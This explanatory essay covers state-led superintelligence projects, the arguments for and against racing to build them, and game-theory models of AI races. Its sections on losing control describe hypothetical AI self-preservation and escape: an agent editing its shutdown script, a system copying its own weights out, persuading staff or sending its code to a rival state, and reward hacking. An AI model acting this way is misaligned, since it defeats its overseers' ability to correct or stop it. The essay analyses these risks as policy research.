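# State-led superintelligence projects and the risk of losing control of them

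## What a state-led superintelligence project is, and what losing control of it means

A state-led superintelligence project is a programme to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people, in which a government sets the aims and the pace. Some strategists want one because they expect that the first country with such a system could dominate all the others. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. Critics reply that a state could build the system but fail to control it, and so destroy the security it was seeking.

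Both camps rely on the same few words but sometimes mean different things by them. Since September 2026, the US government has used one of them with its own meaning.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI at human level or better in every cognitive area. The difference between "most" and "every" probably helps explain why a few researchers think AGI already exists while many others expect it within a decade.

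Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might stand as far above humans as humans stand above frogs or fieldmice. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters for strategy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case getting there first would not matter much. Superintelligence is more likely to give a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including its nuclear deterrent. But it would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere.

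An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps by itself toward a goal. For instance, an agent given a bug report can search the code, write a fix, run the tests and try again if they fail, without anyone approving each step. Military planners would want a superintelligence to have this ability, which also distinguishes it from a nuclear weapon, since a nuclear weapon does nothing until people use it.

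Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or operators intend. How hard this will be for systems smarter than their makers is an open question. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the AI company Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. An aligned system can still cause harm if the people it serves intend harm.

A US federal document with "Super Intelligence" in its title is not, by itself, evidence that anyone in government is trying to build a superintelligence. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order changed only the name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence"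 has the meaning that the US Code already gave to artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. So when the Department of Energy announces awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", it is funding ordinary scientific AI, such as a tool for reasoning about what lies underground. The official meaning may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

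### Degrees of state involvement

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees, and most of these fall short of a state-led project.

The lightest form of state involvement is review. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process in which US agencies examine powerful new models before their wider release. Companies have been asked to give the government 30 days for this review, but they may refuse, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not establish formal licensing. Officials learn what a model can do, but the company still decides what to build and how fast.

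Purchasing gives a government more leverage, since a big customer can ask for changes. According to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. But even a customer of that size mostly chooses among products that others decided to develop.

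Under part-ownership, the state holds shares in a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel, which makes chips and is not a leading developer of AI models, without a seat on the board. A passive stake like this ties public money to the company's success but gives officials little say over its research. A stake with board seats and a veto would give them more say.

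In a directed consortium, companies keep their staff and owners but follow a government's plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects a joint venture between AI companies, cloud-computing firms and the government, perhaps set up through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks this would give private firms a larger role than they have ever had in a weapon of mass destruction.

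In the strongest form, a central project, one government programme replaces the competing companies. The Manhattan Project is the historical example, and Hastings-Woodhouse works through what an AGI version would need. Outright nationalisation might not be necessary. The Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts, so a president could in principle direct all the computing power for large training runs to the government's project. People disagree about whether the courts and Congress would allow this.

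Only the consortium and the central project are fully state-led, because the government sets both the aims and the pace only in those two. The aim matters too. The Secretary of Energy directs the national laboratories in the Genesis Mission, an AI programme introduced in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025), but its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery. The degrees of state involvement can also overlap. The administration with the voluntary review process went well beyond review when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

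### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date", and read literally, it covers a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues (2025) found no definition in the literature that officials could act on, so they proposed three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

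A scale of severity does not show who has lost control or who, if anyone, has gained it. For a state project, this matters as much as severity, so it needs a separate distinction.

Technical loss of control means the operators can no longer correct, restrain or stop the system. Most AI researchers mean this when they talk about losing control. The system need not be hostile, or even have a particular goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on power-seeking systems, but its definition also allows for systems that are merely unpredictable.

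Institutional loss of control means that the authorities responsible for a programme no longer decide what it does, though someone can still direct the technology. A military command might widen a system's use without telling the president, or a contractor might become the only one who understands it well enough to set its tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the idea of control from individuals to coordinated groups, and counts being unable to set or reset goals as one way of losing it. A government that cannot change its own programme's goals has lost control in that sense, even if every machine works as designed.

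Deliberate misuse is a separate danger from loss of control, because the people in charge of the system stay in charge. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system able to overpower foreign states would give the few people who direct it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much more likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner has the same fear about the heads of private AI companies, which is one reason he wants the government in command.

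Protection against misuse can also conflict with technical control. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that armies want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But such a system could also refuse good orders, and its operators may not be able to tell in advance which orders it will refuse.

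Gradual delegation is hard to classify as either an institutional or a technical failure. Officials who are under competitive pressure, or impressed by a system's record, may hand it one decision after another until their approval is a formality. Researchers call this passive loss of control. The failure is institutional as long as the officials could still overrule the system and have it comply. It also becomes technical once they depend on the system so heavily that they could not switch it off if they tried, and that change may have no clear date.

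### Three invented cases

Suppose that in a crisis a president lawfully orders a military AI system to blind a rival's early-warning satellites. The system does so, and the rival takes the blackout for the start of a nuclear attack. The result may be catastrophic, but it is misuse rather than loss of control, because the system did what the president ordered. If a general had given the order and the president had heard of it only afterwards, the loss of control would be institutional, even though the system behaved the same way. If the president had asked only whether the satellites could be blinded, and the system had blinded them to find out, that would be a failure of alignment. It would become a technical loss of control if the operators then tried to call the system off and could not.

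In the second case, a foreign intelligence service steals a copy of the system's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The government that paid for the system still controls the original, but not the copy, so its loss is institutional. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not cover this case, because the thieves control the copy. If the system instead sent its own weights to an outside computer and ran there with no operator, that would be a technical loss of control, though an investigator might find the same traces on the network in both cases.

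In the third case, engineers order an agent to halt, but it keeps running because it has altered the script that would have shut it down. If they then cut the power and the agent stops, its resistance is alarming, but they have kept control, and on the scale of Stix and colleagues this is a deviation at most. If the agent is also running on machines they cannot reach, they have lost control in the technical sense. How bad that is depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone can eventually track it down. A test in which a model resists shutdown is therefore relevant to whether people would lose control of it but does not settle the question, because the outcome also depends on how strong the restraints are.

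### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain enough of a lead to dominate the world, and whether its makers could control what they had built. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, brought a related worry to defence planners in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The report covered complex new military technologies in general, including synthetic biology, and Danzig expected that on a number of occasions "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates". He argued that military superiority deters attacks but not accidents. The idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years. Aschenbrenner's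 essays brought it to a wide public in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later report on how such a project might be secured. Aschenbrenner presented his main claim more as a forecast than a recommendation. He expected some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028, whether people liked it or not. An early reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, found his premises about AI progress and its military importance plausible but disputed that a government takeover followed from them.

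In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark (2024) called this a suicide race. A month later Katzke and Futerman argued that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, as strategists assume, the race is too dangerous to run. They called the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also criticised racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues (2026) add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might start the race.

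The critics' case, put in its most general form, rests on four premises:

1. Pursuit: a state will pursue superintelligence through a directed programme, for strategic advantage.
2. Control: a system that capable, built by available methods, may act against its operators' intentions and resist correction.
3. Conditions: rivalry, secrecy and military purpose make loss of control more likely than it would otherwise be.
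4. Severity: a system able to defeat rival militaries could also defeat the state that built it.

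## The argument, premise by premise

The best-known case for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Many critics replied to it, and some began by accepting his assumptions.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner starts by predicting an intelligence explosion once AI can do the work of AI researchers. Each generation of systems would quickly help build a better one. This would produce billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. A government that used them to develop military technology might make a century of progress in less than a decade.

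Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead in superintelligence could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

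But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is defeating a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner imagines doing this with sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles in their silos, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow these developments, but insists that "no godlike advances are necessary".

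The other half of Aschenbrenner's case is about safety. He accepts that superhuman systems will be hard to control, and thinks their makers may need to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion, or shift much of their computing power from making systems stronger to aligning them. He argues that only a country that is well ahead would have time to do this. The United States could use part of a two-year lead for safety, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin and would almost certainly press on. Once its rivals saw that they had lost, it could offer not to interfere in their affairs, and to share the peaceful benefits, if they accepted safety rules and limits on proliferation.

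Aschenbrenner argues against signing a treaty first. He says Cold War arms control was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government that broke an AI treaty could gain everything. This is a serious objection to relying on shared fear of the technology, because two governments can both be afraid of it and still not trust each other.

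### The internal critique

Katzke and Futerman accepted the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then asked what else followed. This is an internal critique, which is meant to show that a position defeats itself, so the critics do not have to prove the assumptions they take from it.

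They draw two conclusions about loss of control, and the one about severity is much firmer. If a system can overwhelm the forces of a nuclear-armed great power, its escape would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Someone who wants the system because it could beat China's military cannot treat losing control of it as an ordinary industrial accident.

The other conclusion is that the conditions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make control more likely to fail. To give a decisive advantage, a system would have to beat existing armies, every other advanced AI of its day, and any plausible coalition of the two. That would probably require the sudden jump described earlier. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on one that was orders of magnitude stronger, and its developers would have very little time to find new ones.

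Katzke and Futerman claim only that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it does not. They take no position on how likely it is overall. Someone who initially put the risk at one in ten thousand could accept their whole argument, raise that estimate tenfold and still choose to race. To show that racing is self-defeating, they must either assume readers already think the risk is substantial or rely on the other dangers they describe (war between great powers and a concentration of power at home).

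The weakest step in the argument is from a decisive lead to a fast rise in AI capabilities. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman concede that a front-runner might instead pull away through gradual but sustained gains. They think this is less likely because rivals would have time to spy or attack, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

The first of these reasons is shaky. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes that such attacks are a credible threat. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to start a war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. Although they think an obvious intelligence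 explosion might change that, a lead gained slowly would not cause the same alarm.

The second reason is better. Rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs or steal its weights. *Against racing to AGI* notes that companies cannot currently prevent theft by a determined state. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the laboratories to stop such leaks. If that worked, a lead built up gradually might become decisive after all. Losing control of the system would be just as serious, but developers would have had more time to test their methods as its capabilities grew.

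The possibility of attack also matters for Aschenbrenner's safety margin. According to Katzke and Futerman, China would have reason to hold back from attacking only if it thought it could still win the race, and in a race that close nobody could risk pausing. A larger American lead would give the United States time but would also give China a reason to strike. Katzke and Futerman doubt that secrecy could solve this, because data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. Aschenbrenner also sees the danger, and hopes that offering China a deal would prevent an attack. Rendall and colleagues answer that he is assuming a lot, including that China would not strike first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety.

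But critics who argue that attacks on AI programmes are not a credible threat must also accept that this makes a gradual lead more plausible, along with Aschenbrenner's comfortable two-year margin.

### How fast capability could rise

Both Aschenbrenner's fastest scenarios and the critics' argument about likelihood depend on AI improving itself very quickly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which intelligence grows as optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

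Suppose a system does its own research, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. How its intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, which gives exponential growth. If it falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and mathematically intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If it rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

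Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of explosive growth rest on assumptions with too little support. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Bostrom inferred from the history of faster chips and better software that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, was falling. Thorstad argues that it seems to have risen, because hardware improved enormously over fifty years while intelligence improved much less. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists further doubts from other critics, including shortages of computing power and physical limits on self-improvement.

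In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out when growth of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time, which he calls a singularity. The times taken by successive generations must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. If the time per generation shrinks as 1/*n*^1.01, where *n* is the number of the generation, even gains as small as 1/*n* produce a singularity. But if the time shrinks even slightly too slowly for the total to be finite, there is no singularity, however large the gains. So there can be no singularity if every new generation needs at least a month for training and testing.

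However, a state does not need a singularity to win a war. If capability doubled every six months, at a constant rate, a country two years ahead would have systems 16 times as capable as its rival's, by whatever measure was doubling, for as long as the trend continued. Nobody knows whether a 16-fold lead would be decisive. The infinite curve would not show that a lead was decisive either, because people must still turn capability into weapons or cyberattacks.

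Thorstad's historical evidence also comes mostly from decades in which people did nearly all the research. It suggests that progress gets harder, but it cannot show how much research effort will grow once AI supplies it. Rendall and colleagues, who think his paper may be among the strongest against an intelligence explosion, suggest that AI coding agents have arguably begun the feedback loop already. These agents do seem to be adding research effort, but it is still uncertain whether that effort will grow faster than the difficulty of making progress.

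### Premise 1: pursuit

AI might spread through economies as electricity did, in which case there would be no single project to win. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite in *Against racing to AGI*, studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that advances in AI were unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre expected the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, because gains in productivity compound. A government that believed this would probably do better to help hospitals and factories adopt AI than to build a secret laboratory.

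The political scientist James Fearon explains why the spread might be slow in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If an AI system had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions of design and policy, and then an army would have to learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and do not share everything they know. More intelligence does not remove these problems, so the country best at reorganising its defence industry may gain the most.

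Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether there is a level of capability at which a country could dominate everyone one level below, as racers seem to assume. A country might instead need a much larger lead, such as being at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Reaching a level slightly earlier would then be worth little.

These objections are more convincing for AGI than for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept the electricity comparison for AGI. The factories in Fearon's objection are slow largely because people have to run them, but Aschenbrenner expects robots to do that work, and superhuman hacking would hardly need factories.

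The premise might also survive because it is about what states will do, and governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that deterrence depends less on what AGI would do than on what leaders expect it to do. A president who wrongly thinks superintelligence would be decisive has the same motive to pursue it as one who is right.

Leaders may well not believe this. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

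The premise also doesn't fit well with the internal critique, which implies that well-informed governments would prefer mutual restraint. A state would go ahead anyway only if it distrusted its rival or was overconfident about its ability to control superintelligence.

### Premise 2: control

A machine could resist its operators without being conscious. Suppose a government tells a system to keep an air-defence network running whatever happens. The system cannot do this if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown would serve the goal, as would acquiring spare computers. Power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues compare this to neorealist theories of international relations, in which states seek power because it helps keep them safe.

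According to the argument, there are several ways a system could end up with goals its makers did not want. The makers may specify the wrong objective. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a system for good results, but the reward only stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even perfect behaviour in training leaves doubt about a system's goals, because many different goals would produce it. A system that values helpfulness looks the same as one that is helpful because this is how it gets rewarded, until it faces a situation in which helpfulness is not what gets rewarded.

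State sponsorship might add another problem, because governments that want more influence abroad will ask for systems that are good at gaining it. Such a system need not have power for itself as a goal, but if its goals did go wrong, it would already have the skills to gain power.

None of this shows that power-seeking is inevitable. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 evidence review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be "extremely confident" either that misaligned power-seeking is a large existential risk or that it is not one. In a survey of AI researchers from the same year, 40 per cent gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The worry is therefore common among experts, which is some evidence of the risk but not a measurement of it. Some people hope that a very intelligent system would discover what is right and do it. But philosophers disagree about whether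 intelligent beings must reach the same moral conclusions, and even a system that reached them might not act on them.

Rendall and colleagues think the operators would probably fail if they tried to shut down a superintelligence. The system could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade someone to leave it running, or break into critical infrastructure and use that as leverage. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code to a foreign government, with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. International rivalry makes that last route more plausible, because a rival might shelter a system that its enemy was trying to destroy.

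The operators would also have a motive to act before the system grew too strong. A system that anticipated this would have a motive to act earlier still, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

Fearon objects to this kind of reasoning. He thinks nobody can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of, and he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, every defence fails by assumption. He compares arguing this way to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He would rather start with what no intelligence could do, such as predict a coin flip made in private or forecast exactly how a war will unfold.

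Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses once were. That is true, but it does not fully answer Fearon's point about method. Part of their case against relying on pulling the plug depends on the definition of superintelligence, as when they compare people controlling a superintelligence to small children controlling an adult. Their account of how goals go wrong is better supported, since it concerns training methods that already exist. Copying software and persuading people also do not require godlike powers.

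Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency, so his argument doesn't really count against this premise. He also comes close to the critics' conclusion, though for a different reason. He argues that if AI really could gain godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with those powers.

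### Premise 3: conditions

A poorly controlled system might be dangerous whoever built it, so this premise needs separate support. Danzig's warning about accidents offers some, since it applies to all complex new technologies. A country that pursues superiority encounters more of these technologies sooner. Its rivals then copy them, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and an accident in one country can harm another. Danzig sees "little and declining benefit" in the usual remedy of keeping a human in the loop. He also concedes that nobody can estimate the resulting risks reliably, so his argument supports the direction of the effect this premise claims but doesn't establish its size.

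Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how a race could make even good safety research less useful. In the model, developers have a safety range, the highest level of capability they can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level they have reached. Tests can show developers that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but this helps only if they can then slow down or stop, and competition makes that harder.

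Another argument is that a race leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation is at the frontier for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Researchers will then learn less from each generation unless they can work faster too.

A defender of racing can reply that more powerful AI will speed up alignment research. Researchers need powerful systems to study, and those systems may soon do much of the research themselves, so slowing development would also slow safety work. This reply has some force, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. But a competitor under pressure will be tempted to use its automated researchers to build a stronger system instead, and no amount of automated research would settle the political questions between rival governments.

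Secrecy could increase the risk of losing control. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, warns that a military programme would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard technical problems need. But secrecy might also keep dangerous systems from thieves and slow imitators, which could reduce the pressure to hurry. The net effect depends on how many outside experts a secret programme can bring in and whether anyone who discovers a problem has the authority to stop the work.

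Aschenbrenner would accept much of this premise. He wants a large lead because he thinks a close race would be terribly dangerous. He disagrees with the critics mainly about whether anyone can create such a lead without provoking the close race he fears.

### Premise 4: severity

Fearon gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this kind of deterrent, a superintelligence would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

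The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them all together, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also add decoys or keep its bombers in the air. A defence would have to stop missiles that changed course unpredictably, and even if it stopped them all, an enemy could try smuggling bombs in, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon makes an exception for something like mind control of enemy leaders, but he considers it fanciful.

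Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think that a disarming strike would work. Their more useful reply is that even a mistaken fear of such a strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

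If Fearon is right, however, his argument weakens the case for racing more than it weakens the critics' case. Without a decisive advantage, the main reason to race disappears, and Fearon himself concludes that fear of China getting there first does not justify extreme measures. The internal critique would no longer apply, but it would not be refuted, because it only concerns what follows if the racers are right.

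Nuclear deterrence may not protect a state from its own AI system either. Deterrence works by threatening something the other side values, and an escaped AI has no cities to threaten. Its computers may be inside the country that is trying to stop it. Some of Fearon's countermeasures would still help, such as keeping nuclear command systems off outside networks. But a system built into a government's own defences might have detailed information about them and permission to use parts of them, which would make the builder an easier target than its rival.

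The premise still has a gap. A superintelligence might give a country its advantage by designing weapons that people build and operate. If the system's operators lose control of it, they still have the factories, the weapons and the soldiers. The system could defeat a rival only with their help, and they would not help it defeat their own country. So the inference is valid only if the system can win by itself, or can get what it needs by hacking or persuasion. The robot factories and autonomous drones in Aschenbrenner's forecast would largely close this gap, because a state that automates more of its military gives an escaped system more to use against it.

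### If there is no decisive advantage

Someone who rejects decisive advantage can still accept premise 2. Training and incentives might lead a system to acquire unwanted goals even if it only ran a power grid. But a weaker system would be easier to contain, so the claim that nobody could switch it off would need evidence about that system and the restraints on it.

Much of premise 3 would survive as well. The kind of accident Danzig describes requires only complicated technology, and governments might cut corners for smaller prizes than world domination. But Katzke and Futerman's argument would lose its basis, because it depends on a very fast rise. The pressure to hurry should also ease, at least among leaders who understood that being second was tolerable.

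The harm in premise 4 would be smaller, but it could still be very large. Fearon's own greatest worry is that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons. A misaligned system with the same knowledge might kill a great many people without defeating an army or coming close to destroying the state.

Cooperation should also become easier if a short lead is not decisive. A country that keeps to an agreement while its rival cheats has time to notice and respond, and a country that pauses to fix a safety problem can catch up afterwards. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because, he argues, a country that cheats could gain everything within months, but that is true only if a short lead is decisive.

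## Models and war games of a race between states

How rival governments respond to each other partly determines whether a race would make a state lose control of its own system. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. In war games, people play the roles of the governments so that observers can see what the players do.

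### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

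Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, which is also the chance that its AI works, the other team can win only by dropping its own safety level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the other team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where 1 − *e* is the value of a rival's success. The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better to cut corners and win. So the leader's safety level is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

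With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The weaker team never wins in this model, but the leader takes reckless risks to keep it from winning. The result partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a lead of 0.5 would let the leader take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team draws its capability at random from a range. If enmity is 1 and capability runs from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

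| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a close race more likely. More surprisingly, knowing who is ahead can also increase the danger. When two teams know nothing about each other's position, cutting corners on safety gains them too little to be worth the risk. When they know both positions exactly, some pairs discover that they are nearly level and take great risks. Others discover a large gap, which lets the leader take full precautions, but teams with no information already do so, and these races therefore don't offset the added danger of the close ones.

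Both results have exceptions. The race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, if capability matters little and enmity is low. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Merging a country's companies into a central project would remove domestic rivals, but it could also raise enmity with other countries. Suppose one American company leads another by 0.05 and a Chinese company by 0.2, and enmity between all three is 0.5. To stay ahead of its American rival, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90 per cent. If the American companies merge, their only rival is the Chinese company, and the risk falls to 60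 per cent. But if China sees the merged project as a bid for military dominance, and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 80 per cent. If the Chinese company had been the closest rival from the start, the merger and the resulting enmity would have raised the risk from 60 to 80 per cent, unless pooling their researchers also gave the Americans a larger lead.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, safety is only a handicap, although an army might get more use from a system that reliably follows orders, and the teams have no way to make an agreement. But the model does show that a race can produce a high risk of disaster even when every team understands the danger and would suffer from the disaster, which supports the rivalry part of the conditions premise.

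### Taking one risk to avoid another

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government knowingly accepts a large risk of losing control. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. It regards Chinese domination as just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead because that carries the lower risk.

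The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the United States makes a loss of control five times as likely by building the system, raising the chance from 2 to 10 per cent. The American decision to build also depends on treating loss of control and domination as equally bad. On the same assumption about China, a government that thought losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as domination would hold back.

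Fear of a disaster may not restrain a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this situation with a nuclear first strike. Let *π* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *V* the value of success, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is positive, so *V* must be greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is zero and the strike has a one in ten chance of success, *V* must be more than nine times *D*.

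A government can avoid nuclear retaliation by not striking, but in the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not make a global disaster any less likely. *D* is therefore the same whether or not the state waits, and even a worse disaster would not make racing less attractive. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one side's restraint has no effect on the other's.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

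Katzke and Futerman reject that assumption. In their trust dilemma, restraint by both sides is worth 10 to each, and racing by both is worth 1 to each. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In this table, the state choosing the row gets the first number in each pair:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

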